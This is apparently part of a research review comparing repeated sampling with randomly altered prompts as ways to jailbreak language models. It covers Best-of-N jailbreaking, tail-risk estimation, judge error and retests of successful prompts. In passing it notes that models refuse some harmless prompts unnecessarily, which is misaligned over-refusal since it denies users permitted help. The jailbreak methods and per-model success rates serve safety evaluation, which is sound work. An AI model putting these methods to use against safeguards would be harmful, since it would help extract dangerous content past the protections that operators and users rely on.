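The peak therefore depends on how the software samples as well as on the model. Howard and colleagues switched this model to a sampling rule that discards more unlikely tokens when the temperature is high, which kept the text readable. They then drew ten answers to each prompt that the model refuses under greedy decoding. The share of these prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal was 3.2% at temperature 1, 5.9% at 1.5 and 15.6% at 2. More randomness keeps weakening refusals well past temperature 1, as long as the text stays coherent.

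The seven models in this experiment include some released long after Huang and colleagues' work, and none of them refused completely reliably. The table gives the same measure for four of them:

| Model | Temperature 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |

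These percentages measure how often ten tries get past a greedy refusal, not how often an attack succeeds. They are an upper limit on how often ten tries would produce harm from those prompts, because an answer that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing harmful, and some of the prompts were harmless ones that the models had refused unnecessarily. The non-refusal labels look sound, since human annotators agreed with all 25 in a sample they checked. Howard and colleagues tested the newer models with reasoning mode switched off.

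Rules that discard unlikely tokens can also protect a model. In the earlier example, the token that opens a compliant answer has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1. Qwen2.5-7B's default settings keep at most 20 tokens at each step, and only as many as are needed to reach 80% of the probability. Those settings would remove such a token, so repeating the request would never draw it. The model could still turn towards compliance at a later token, but p may be considerably higher when measured without these rules than under the default settings. Larsen measured without them, as did Beyer and colleagues.

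### Estimating very small probabilities

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed request, which is p, down to much smaller values. They first did it by brute force, with 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. The table compares the share of requests with at least one harmful answer with the result of a single greedy answer:

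| Model | Greedy, 1 answer | Temperature 1, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gives harmful answers to about five of the 313 requests. When each request is repeated 10,000 times, it gives at least one harmful answer to about 232. The other 227 or so look safe in a standard test, but their probability p of a harmful answer is large enough for repetition to produce one. Olmo 3 7B has about 55 such requests. The models' safety ranking also depends on the number of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few attempts and less safe beyond about 1,000.

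Even if a request produces no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, its probability p of producing one isn't exactly zero. At temperature 1, the softmax gives every token some probability, so every possible text can occur unless a sampling rule discards tokens. If p is 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that all 10,000 answers will be harmless. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no harmful answer in 10,000 independent attempts can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.0003.

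With this many answers, the judge has to be extremely accurate, because one false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers would be enough to flag 63% of requests at least once. If false alarms were spread evenly over Olmo 3 7B's answers, a rate of 2 in 100,000 would produce the whole 17.9%, so the judge's true rate on that model can't be much higher. The same rate on Llama 3.1 8B would explain only about 18 of its 74 percentage points, but the rate may be higher there because Llama may write more of the hedged answers that confuse a judge. Angell and colleagues also set a stricter score threshold than Beyer and colleagues did, 0.75 instead of 0.5. This and the different set of requests probably explain much of the gap between the two greedy results for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.6% and 16%.

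Brute force at this scale is expensive, and the main contribution of the paper is a cheaper estimate. It uses importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, and then gives each answer a weight to correct for the alteration. If Q(x) is the probability of answer x under the altered model and P(x) its probability under the original, the estimate from k answers is

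p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) P(x_i) / Q(x_i),

where h(x_i) is 1 if the judge rates answer i harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the altered model as under the original counts as one hundredth of an answer. On average the estimate equals the true p, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate a p of around 0.0001 from 500 answers. A tester who made 500 ordinary attempts at such a request would see no harmful answer about 95% of the time, and would then record a p of zero.

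The method needs access to the model's weights, so only developers and testers of open models can use it. The comparison with direct sampling left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary answers had contained nothing harmful, so it didn't confirm the smallest estimates, for which the method would be most useful. The experiments covered only single requests to models that answer without a separate chain of thought.

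### From one wording to many

All of these designs measure p for one exact wording, on one model, under one set of sampling rules. With enough repeats and a good judge, a tester can use them to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need if the attacker never changed the request, but not how much the attacker would gain from changing it.

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated p for every version. The estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated p was about 1 in a million for the original and 0.19 for the most successful rewording. An attacker who picked one of the 25 rewordings at random for each attempt would have a mean success probability, m, of about 0.0076 (0.19/25) even if the other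 24 never worked, which is roughly 8,000 times the original's p.

This is only one example, and the estimate for the original is too small to check by ordinary sampling. A full rewording by a capable model also changes the text more than a slight random alteration does. To find out what slight alterations add, testers have to compare them with plain repeats of the same requests, using the same number of attempts and the same judge.

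## Experiments comparing repeated requests with varied requests

Two groups published experiments in late 2024 comparing repeated requests with varied ones, and their results conflict. Hughes and colleagues found that slight random changes to a request produced far more successes than the same number of plain repeats. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, found that at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, similar changes lowered success on most of the models they compared. If Vega's result held generally, a tester could resend each request unchanged and miss few successful jailbreaks.

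### Five hundred repeats against five hundred variants

Hughes and colleagues used 159 direct requests from HarmBench, leaving out copyright requests and those with a passage of context. For plain resampling, they sent each request unchanged 500 times at temperature 1 and again at temperature 0. For Best-of-N jailbreaking, they made a new random change before each attempt. They changed the characters in text requests, the typography in requests shown as images, and the sound in spoken requests. They tested 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

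GPT-4o judged the answers using HarmBench's grading instructions. Extra rules discarded common false alarms, such as very short answers and answers that only restated the request. People then read every answer that was still flagged and counted it as harmful if it gave information relevant to the request, even if that information was incomplete. This human review makes the results more trustworthy than those where an automatic judge made the final decision.

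Each run stopped at the first flagged answer, and the team did not resume it if a reader later judged that answer a false alarm. Some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a later attempt. Altered prompts cause an extra kind of false alarm, in which the model only tries to decipher the text, so stopping early probably understates the success of varied prompts more than that of plain repeats.

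With 500 attempts at temperature 1, the text results were:

| Model | Varied prompts | Ratio to plain repeats | Implied rate for plain repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 3.5 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (probably) | 56% | 22 | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o (probably) | 68% | 3.5 | 19% |

The word "probably" is there because Hughes and colleagues seem to have swapped two model names. Their text attributes the 56% to GPT-4o and the 68% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their cost table lists 66.0% for GPT-4o and 56.6% for Claude at 500 attempts. The table above is also based on the assumption that each ratio belongs with its percentage. If the ratios belong with the names as printed, plain repeats succeeded on about 3% of requests for GPT-4o and 16% for Claude. On either reading, varied prompts succeeded far more often than plain repeats.

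The ratios are easy to misread. A rate of 2.5% is four requests out of 159, so one more success would have lowered the ratio from 22 to 18, and one fewer would have raised it to 30. The ratio is also limited by the success rate of plain repeats. If they succeed on 19% of requests, no method can do more than about five times as well. Measured in percentage points, the gains on the last two models in the table were similar, at 54 and 49.

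A more useful measure is the number of varied prompts needed to match 500 plain repeats. In the cost table, the success rates after 50 varied prompts are 7.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 33.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 41.8% for GPT-4o. On Gemini, 50 varied prompts did about as well as 500 repeats, and on the other two models they did much better. Across this set of requests, varying the prompt was worth at least ten times as many attempts, though the ratio m/p for a single request could be far from ten.

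### What changes at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the success rate of plain repeats stayed flat over 500 attempts on every text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and on Claude 3 Opus none succeeded. Varied prompts at the same temperature kept gaining successes with more attempts. Hughes and colleagues think rounding on the servers contributed little to these gains. The flat rates for plain repeats support this view, since rounding affects both kinds of attempt.

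In longer runs, with 10,000 varied prompts per text request, moving from temperature 1 to temperature 0 lowered the success rate by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other models in between. The rates at temperature 1 were 92.5% and 49.7%, so the rates at temperature 0 must have been about 92% and 22%.

Together, the experiments cover all four combinations of same or altered request and temperature 0 or 1. Each pairing isolates one source of chance:

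- With the request unchanged, moving from temperature 0 to 1 shows what random sampling achieves by itself.
- At temperature 0, moving from repeats to variants shows what the altered prompts achieve almost without sampling.
- At temperature 1, the same move shows what the alterations add for an attacker who could already resample.
- With the request altered each time, moving from temperature 0 to 1 shows what sampling adds to the alterations.

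To choose between repeating and varying a request at temperature 1, an attacker needs a comparison of the two methods at that temperature. If researchers compared varied prompts only with a single greedy answer, they would credit the variations with successes that resampling the original request could also have produced.

On most of the text models, altering the prompts mattered much more than sampling. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, more than half of the successes disappeared at temperature 0. The altered prompts may often have made the model more likely to comply without making compliance its most likely answer. Hughes and colleagues tested this directly in a follow-up by resending the successful prompts.

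### Images and speech

For images, the baseline was a picture of the request in plain white text on a black background. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 500 repeats of that picture at temperature 1 produced no harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues report that varied images succeeded on 56% of requests in this comparison, but elsewhere they report only 33% for Claude after 7,200 varied images. The share of requests with at least one success cannot fall with more attempts, so the 56%, which matches GPT-4o's rate after 7,200 images, must be a mistake. Variation clearly helped on Claude, since the baseline was zero, but how much it helped at 500 attempts is unknown.

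Varied speech recordings at temperature 1 succeeded 3 times as often as repeats of the same recording on GPT-4o's voice interface, and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Temperature also mattered more for speech than for text or images. Hughes and colleagues suggest that audio systems filter their input heavily, which could remove part of each alteration and make success depend more on sampling.

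### The study with 25 attempts

Vega and colleagues sent small open models 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection covering 45 categories of potentially unsafe requests. They tried each request 25 times. They varied the wording by replacing, inserting or deleting single characters at random, or by adding a block of random characters. They published results for eight models at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1.

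Under greedy decoding, character changes helped on all eight models. The average gain over the unaltered request was between 7 and 20 percentage points, and exceeded 10 points on every model except Llama 3.1 8B. An unaltered request has only one greedy answer, so this comparison is between 25 different prompts and effectively one attempt.

The comparison at temperature 1 is fairer, because the unaltered request also gets 25 sampled answers. (The caption of the results table labels the unaltered figures as single-attempt rates, but the method section describes 25 samples, and the steep rise with temperature fits that description.) The table below gives the share of requests with at least one flagged answer, averaged over the three kinds of character change:

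| Model | Same request, greedy | Altered, greedy | Same request, temperature 1 | Altered, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 38% | 26% | 41% |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 46% | 45% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 28% | 34% | 28% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 75% | 77% | 82% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41% | 69% | 87% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 91% | 92% | 95% |
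| Zephyr 7B | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

By this count, character changes still raised success on five models at temperature 1, made no difference on one, and reduced it on Llama 3.1 and Vicuna. Adding a block of random characters at the start or end of the request lowered success on all eight models, by up to 24 points on Vicuna.

Vega and colleagues draw a more negative conclusion because they hold altered prompts to a stricter standard. They count a request as broken if at least one of the 25 answers is flagged, but require at least two when characters are inserted or deleted and at least three when characters are replaced. Under these rules, the average gain from character changes at temperature 1 was about 4 points on Llama 2 and Phi 3, close to zero on Llama 3, and negative on the other five models. Deleting characters was the only change that helped on all three named models, by 6.2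 points on Llama 2, 4.0 on Llama 3 and 6.7 on Phi 3.

Both studies found that repeating a request at temperature 0 gains little or nothing, and that the success of altered prompts depends only moderately on temperature. On Vega's models, moving from greedy decoding to temperature 1 changed the success of altered prompts by 10 points or less, while it raised the success of the unaltered request by 11 to 46 points. The studies disagree about how much more often altered prompts succeed than plain repeats at temperature 1.

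Vega and colleagues' figures give little support for their suggestion that providers might reduce the risk from random changes by not offering greedy decoding. The advantage of altered prompts shrinks at temperature 1 mainly because the unaltered request succeeds more often there. Even under the stricter thresholds, altered prompts did no worse at temperature 1 than under greedy decoding on seven of the eight models, and on the eighth, Llama 3.1, they did worse by less than half a point.

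### Does the judge's threshold explain the disagreement?

Counting a single flagged answer as success would favour altered prompts, which is a good reason for the stricter standard. Vega and colleagues labelled 1,220 sets of 25 answers by hand. Among sets with no compliant answer, the judge wrongly flagged at least one answer in 2.4% of those from unaltered requests and 19.7% of those from requests with replaced characters. Requiring three flagged answers cut the false-alarm rate for replaced characters to 4.9%, but the test then missed 10.2% of the sets that did contain a compliant answer.

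These error rates allow a rough correction. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of the harmless sets and misses a share g of the harmful ones, then

true rate ≈ (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − g).

Applied to replaced characters at temperature 1, the formula gives:

| Model | Same request | Altered, counting one flagged answer | Altered, requiring three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 30% | 30% |
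| Phi 3 Small | 42% | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 49% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 9% | 15% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 83% | 81% | 82% |
| Vicuna 7B | 95% | 78% | 73% |

After the correction, the two ways of counting roughly agree on every model except Phi 3. Replacing characters helped the attack on Phi 3 and perhaps slightly on Llama 2, made little difference on Llama 3 and Qwen 2, and weakened it on Llama 3.1 and Vicuna. With 450 requests, a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. The correction also assumes that the judge made the same errors on every model and at every temperature, which is probably not exactly true.

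The choice of threshold affects how large the gains look, but it does not cause the disagreement. Hughes and colleagues still found large gains after having people check the flagged answers.

### Does the number of attempts explain it?

For a single request, the larger of m and p determines the ranking for any number of attempts N. Across a set of requests, the ranking can reverse as N changes, because variation may help with some requests and hurt with others.

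Suppose that half of the requests in a set have p = 0.05 and the other half have p = 0.00001. Variation lowers the first group to m = 0.02 and raises the second to m = 0.002. The average success rates are then:

| Attempts | Plain repeats | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% | 22% |
| 500 | 50% | 82% |

With 25 attempts, the result depends mostly on the easier group, which variation has made harder to break. With 500 attempts, both methods break nearly all of the easier group, and variation also breaks most of the harder one. A study like Vega's could therefore find that variation lowers the success rate, while a study like Hughes's would find that it raises it, even with the same model and requests.

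There is some evidence that rankings of attack methods reverse in practice as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini with random text changes and with prompts from ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write attacks. ADV-LLM succeeded more often with one attempt, but random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

But the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, 50 varied prompts did at least as well as 500 repeats, so the advantage on those models appeared early. Nobody knows whether the advantage would have appeared on Vega's models with 500 attempts.

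### Does the starting probability explain it?

The models Hughes tested nearly always refused unaltered requests. A single unaltered attempt succeeded on 0.6% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so random changes could raise the chance of success far more than they could lower it.

Four of the eight models that Vega and colleagues tested, Qwen 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Zephyr, answered between 77% and 98% of the requests with 25 plain repeats, so even a perfect attack could have added only 2 to 23 percentage points. Vega and colleagues classify Vicuna, Mistral and Zephyr as models without explicit safety training. Larger increases were possible on the other four models, and character changes raised the success rate on three of them when one flagged answer was enough to count as a success.

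An already high success rate leaves little room for gains, but that can't explain why varying the requests lowered the rate on Vicuna from 87% to 78%. Random changes to requests that Vicuna usually answers would not cause this drop, because 25 attempts would still succeed on nearly all of them. The losses must come from requests that already had a fairly low chance of success per attempt (p), which the changes lowered further.

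Llama 3.1 8B fits the explanation worst. It refused more than most of the other models, yet altered prompts were still less successful on it. For each kind of change, the success rate was also almost the same at all three temperatures. With a random block at the end of the request, it was 16.9% each time, while the rate for the unaltered request rose from 14% to 34%. Random characters may make this model more likely to refuse, in a way that sampling rarely overcomes. An unnoticed difference in how the altered and unaltered runs were set up could also produce this pattern, and repeating the experiment would test that.

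Plain resampling works on Llama 3.1 8B, where Angell and colleagues reached a 74% attack success rate with 10,000 repeats. Hughes and colleagues reached 94% with 10,000 varied prompts on a model they call Llama 3 8B in one place and Llama 3.1 8B in another. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the 20-point gap only suggests that varying the prompts helps. The gap is much smaller than the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

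The uniformity of a model's refusals may partly explain why varying the prompt helps more in some cases than in others. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests by Qwen2.5-7B began with "I'm sorry, but I". If a model gives such an opening nearly all of the probability, sampling rarely produces anything else, and an attacker has to change the prompt to make other openings more likely. Repeating the same prompt already achieves much of what variation could if the model spreads probability across more openings.

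### Do the requests or the alterations explain it?

The choice of requests probably explains part of the difference in starting probability. SORRY-Bench includes unqualified medical, legal and financial advice, adult content, and political and religious promotion, and many models do not treat some of these as harmful. When Vega and colleagues tested GPT-4o in November 2024, it answered 34.9% of the unaltered requests under greedy decoding. Hughes and colleagues used only direct requests for plainly harmful content. They also left out copyright, where Larsen found the most compliance and some of the least stable refusals. A set with more borderline requests favours plain resampling, because these are likely to succeed within a few repeats.

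Another difference is that Hughes and colleagues applied several kinds of character change to each prompt, while Vega and colleagues applied one kind at a time, more lightly. Heavier changes risk making the request unintelligible, but they can also move it further from the wording that safety training covered. When Vega and colleagues made their character changes stronger under greedy decoding, success tended to rise. This suggests that their changes were, if anything, too weak, and that garbled text was probably not the main reason for the losses at temperature 1, although they did not repeat the check at that temperature.

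Blocks of random characters barely became more effective as they grew longer. Vega and colleagues suggest that the model can ignore a separate block because it leaves the tokens of the request unchanged. Changes inside words alter those tokens. The explanation fits the results with greedy decoding, but it doesn't explain why a block would lower success at temperature 1. If the model ignored the block, success should have stayed the same.

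The starting probability and the choice of requests together best explain most of the disagreement. Varying the prompt has the greatest advantage over repeating it when the model firmly refuses a plainly harmful request and the attacker can make hundreds of attempts. On models that refuse less consistently, 25 plain repeats can do as well as 25 slightly altered prompts, and sometimes better. The two causes can't be fully separated, because no model was used in both studies to compare repeats and variants at temperature 1. Running both methods for 500 attempts on the same models, with requests from both collections, would show how much each cause contributes.

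### Later tests and newer models

Later work has mostly confirmed that varied prompts succeed, without measuring how often plain repeats would succeed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rerun of Best-of-N jailbreaking with the original code. After 7,200 attempts, the method had succeeded on 98% of requests for Llama 2 7B and 82% for Gemma 2 2B, both without added defences. The rate for Llama 2 was already 91.4% after 1,200 attempts. These are small, older models, and the figures cover only varied prompts.

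The version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds tests on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and Hughes and colleagues describe the method as similarly effective there. In an online comment on the first version, Hughes reported an attack success rate of 69.2% for the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 varied prompts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering. He thought training for reasoning had made o1-mini somewhat more robust.

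The missing resampling baseline matters more for reasoning models than for ordinary ones, because their long chains of thought can diverge at many points when a request is repeated. Plain resampling might therefore come closer to the results of varied prompts than it did on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or it might stay far behind if the reasoning reliably ends in refusal. The figure for o1-mini is consistent with both.

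The same problem affects multi-turn attacks, which spread a request over several messages in one conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares them with single-message prompts written for the same harmful aims, with one attempt at each, and finds that the conversations succeed more often. But a six-turn conversation gives the model six chances to answer instead of one. To find out whether the conversation itself helps, a tester would have to resend the single message until both methods had used the same number of answers. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a higher success rate for multi-turn methods in general may reflect better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or "simply a larger search budget".

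## Follow-up tests of the prompts that succeeded

When an attacker varies a prompt until the model answers a harmful request, the successful prompt may have made compliance much more likely, or the attacker may have been lucky with an ordinary prompt. To find out which, Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times, unchanged, at temperature 1 and at temperature 0. A prompt's reliability is the share of these repeats that produce another harmful answer.

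### How often a successful prompt works again

Average reliability varied widely between models:

| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
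| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

The text columns average about 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. The paper reports an average of about 20% in the introduction, 30% in the results, and, in the table's caption, 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0. Weighting each model by its number of broken requests gives 30% at temperature 1, which may be the source of the 30% in the results. The same weighting gives 34% at temperature 0, so the 47% is probably a mistake. An average of 47% would mean that greedy decoding makes successful prompts much more reliable, but the figures for individual models show gains of 0.1 to 8 percentage points.

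At temperature 0, the prompts tended to work again either nearly every time or almost never. This is expected, because the same prompt should get the same response each time at temperature 0, apart from differences caused by rounding on the server. The prompts were presumably found at temperature 1, since nearly all prompts found at temperature 0 would have worked again at that temperature.

The average at temperature 0 is therefore roughly the share of successful prompts that made compliance the model's most likely response. This share was about half for the Claude models but only 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so most of the prompts that succeeded on Gemini made compliance possible but not likely. This is consistent with the results of running the whole attack at temperature 0, which lost many more successes on Gemini 1.5 Pro than on Claude 3 Opus.

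An average can also hide large differences between prompts. Successful speech recordings worked again 15% of the time on average. But when Hughes and colleagues took the recordings that had succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Flash and sent each one 200 times, the median recording worked only about 2% of the time. A minority of fairly reliable recordings produced most of the repeat successes.

### How selection affects a retest

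A prompt that has succeeded once is not a random sample of the variants. A variant with p = 0.1 is ten times as likely to produce a success as one with p = 0.01, so the successful prompts include more than their share of good variants. For a single request, the expected repeat rate R is

R = Σ_v w_v p_v² / Σ_v w_v p_v = m + (variance of p_v) / m,

where w_v, p_v and their mean m have the same meanings as before. If every variant has the same p, R equals m. The more the variants differ, the further R rises above m.

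A retest can therefore distinguish between sets of variants that have the same attack success rate. In the earlier worked example, the one-in-ten mix of variants and the set of equal variants gave the attacker the same chance of success, but a successful prompt from the mix would work again 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for one from the equal set.

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that the variants of a request can't all have been equally likely to succeed. Of the requests that the attack eventually broke, 57% took more than 50 varied attempts. If all variants of a request were equally likely to succeed, those slow requests would have repeat rates of only about 1% or 2%. Even if the other 43% of requests had succeeded on every attempt, the average repeat rate would be about 44%, below the measured 46%. Some alterations must have raised p far above the average for their request,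 and also far above the original's p, since the model almost always refused the unaltered requests.

Selection also explains why a successful prompt usually does worse on a retest. When it is discovered, it has succeeded in its only attempt, so its measured success rate is 100%. Its true p is nearly always lower, because when many mediocre variants are tried, some succeed by chance. Similarly, when a tester tries many prompts a few times each and reports the best one, that prompt's measured rate is partly due to luck, and new attempts are needed to estimate how much.

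Biroli measured this spread by taking 300 answers from each of 100 variants per request. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the distribution fitted to p was a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.41 and 8. Its mean is 0.41/8.41, or 4.9%. After one success, the expected chance of another is 1.41/9.41, or 15%, and after two successes it is 23%. The same calculation with Biroli's typical values for random character changes gives a mean of about 1.5% and a chance of about 9% that a prompt that succeeded once will succeed again. These rates come from the lenient judge, but they show how a prompt can be several times better than average and still fail most of the time.

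Pooling successes from many requests introduces another kind of selection, because most of the successes come from easy requests. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), an automatic judge counted 26,946 successes among 795,000 altered prompts sent to Llama 3 8B Instruct, or 3.4%. A retest of prompts drawn from those successes would give a repeat rate above 3.4% even if every variant of a given request were equally likely to succeed. The retest by Hughes and colleagues largely avoids this problem because each attack stopped at its first success, which left at most one prompt per request.

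The judge's verdicts can also vary. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested prompts from four jailbreak methods, including Best-of-N. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of a single harmful verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0, so random variation in its verdicts had caused it. The test used only about ten requests, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

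When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only prompts that had succeeded ten times in a row during the attack, the success rate under the ten-verdict rule rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. This means some of the failed repeats in Hughes and colleagues' retest could be harmful answers that the judge missed. Human review had already removed false alarms from the original successes.

### Does the method find patterns or exploit randomness?

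Hughes and colleagues conclude that their method works by "exploiting system randomness rather than discovering reliable harmful patterns". This description fits the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro fairly well. It is too strong for the Claude models, because about half of the successful prompts worked nearly every time under greedy decoding. The attacker finds these prompts by chance but can then reuse them reliably for the same request. Varied prompts also kept succeeding at temperature 0, which would not have happened if the attack depended only on lucky sampling.

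The claim is better supported if "patterns" means a rule for predicting which alterations will work. Hughes and colleagues looked for such a rule in text by giving the models separate lists of prompts that had succeeded and failed against them, and asking for a description of each list. The models' responses identified no differences. Each speech alteration is a set of numbers, such as a change in speed or pitch. The successful speech alterations formed clusters, but the clusters did not match the topics of the requests.

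Alterations of speech also transferred poorly between requests. The team applied the same 480 random combinations to every spoken request, and none succeeded on more than 4% of the requests with Gemini 1.5 Flash or Pro. A combination that raised p to 0.15 for every request would have succeeded on about 15% of them even with one attempt at each, so none of the 480 was that effective across requests.

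The speech data showed a faint pattern, however. The team trained classifiers to separate successful from unsuccessful recordings. The best one scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the classifiers did worst without information about the alterations. Gemini 1.5 Flash also described the successful recordings as more robotic and the unsuccessful ones as more varied and human-sounding.

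These searches labelled each prompt by the result of a single attempt, so they could easily have missed a stronger pattern. For most requests, a variant with p = 0.15 is very good, but it would be labelled unsuccessful 85% of the time. Estimating p for each variant from many answers, as Biroli did, removes most of this noise.

Small changes to a successful recording made it less reliable. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, resending the same file worked 14.6% of the time. Recreating the file with the same settings worked 9.7% of the time, although the two versions sounded identical and their waveforms differed only slightly. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" before applying the alterations cut the rate to 2.5%.

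Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that audio models are very sensitive to small changes, but selection would also cause some of the drop. The original recording was chosen because it worked, and a changed version keeps only part of what made it better than average. Making the same small changes to recordings chosen at random would show how much of the drop is due to sensitivity.

### Some requests are harder on every model

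Although successful alterations are hard to predict, the difficulty of a request is fairly consistent across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many varied attempts each one needed, with requests that never succeeded tied for last place. They compared the rankings between models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For most pairs of models, it was between 0.6 and 0.8.

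That is close to the highest value one could expect. When the team repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds, the runs' rankings correlated at 0.78 and 0.86. Changing the model therefore alters the order of difficulty only a little more than rerunning the attack on the same model does. This may be because developers train their models to refuse much the same things, but the correlations can't confirm it.

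The version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers was an exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. Hughes and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers protect best against different requests than ordinary safety training does. A tester who chose the hardest requests by attacking other models could therefore misjudge which are hardest for this one.

The number of attempts was less consistent than the order, and for a single request it often differed between models by several orders of magnitude. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, but chance alone can produce large gaps. If a request has the same small per-attempt success probability m in two runs, the number of attempts needed for a first success will differ by a factor of ten or more about 18% of the time. The number of attempts in one successful run is therefore a poor estimate of how hard a request is.

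### Possible causes inside the model

Nobody has established why small changes to a request can shift the odds of refusal so much. Vega and colleagues hypothesize that changing characters alters the request's tokens, which can produce a sequence that keeps the original meaning but looks unlike anything in the model's safety training. They leave finding the cause to future work.

Experiments show that a change in tokens can weaken refusal even when no character changes. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) kept the text of harmful requests identical and changed only how it was split into tokens. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 tended to comply least with the standard split, and unusual splits could draw harmful answers.

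But p varied greatly between variants in Biroli's main experiments even though the noise didn't change the tokens. In both experiments, the model receives an input unlike those it usually sees, which fits the broader idea about safety training.

If that idea is right, training a model to refuse altered requests should protect it against similar alterations. Vega and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr 7B that its developers had trained to refuse requests followed by an optimised string about 20 tokens long. The model was also safer when the string was random. The protection held for longer strings but faded for shorter ones. But the model also refused harmless requests more often when they ended in a long random string. It may have learned to treat the string itself as a reason to refuse, so the result only partly supports the idea.

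At temperature 1, blocks of random characters lowered jailbreak success on all eight of Vega and colleagues' models, so unfamiliar input does not always weaken refusal. A full explanation has to account for both increases and decreases in success.

Biroli's measurements of models' internal activity come closest to showing what the alterations do. A linear function of that activity at the end of the prompt explained 70% of the variation in log p between variants of the same request in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 9B it explained only 19%, partly because the estimates of p were too noisy for any function to explain more than about 44%.

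In Llama 3.1 8B, the explained share rose from 32% at layer 12 of 32 to 64% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 29. At the input layer it was zero in every model. Biroli takes this as a sign that the function does not simply read the words, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measurement was taken at the last token of the prompt, which normally belongs to the fixed chat template. Biroli added no noise to the template, so this token would be the same for every variant at the input layer.

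Biroli also tested whether the activity that predicts success causes it. Large pushes along the predictive direction raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while equally large pushes in a random direction had little effect. But a push of the size that alterations normally produce changed log p by only 0.03, whereas the correlation between variants predicted a change of about 1.03. The shifts in prompt noise described earlier changed log p by 0.93 for the same movement along this direction, close to the prediction. Movement along the direction therefore predicts how the alterations affect p, but the alterations must change p mainly through other parts of the model's activity.

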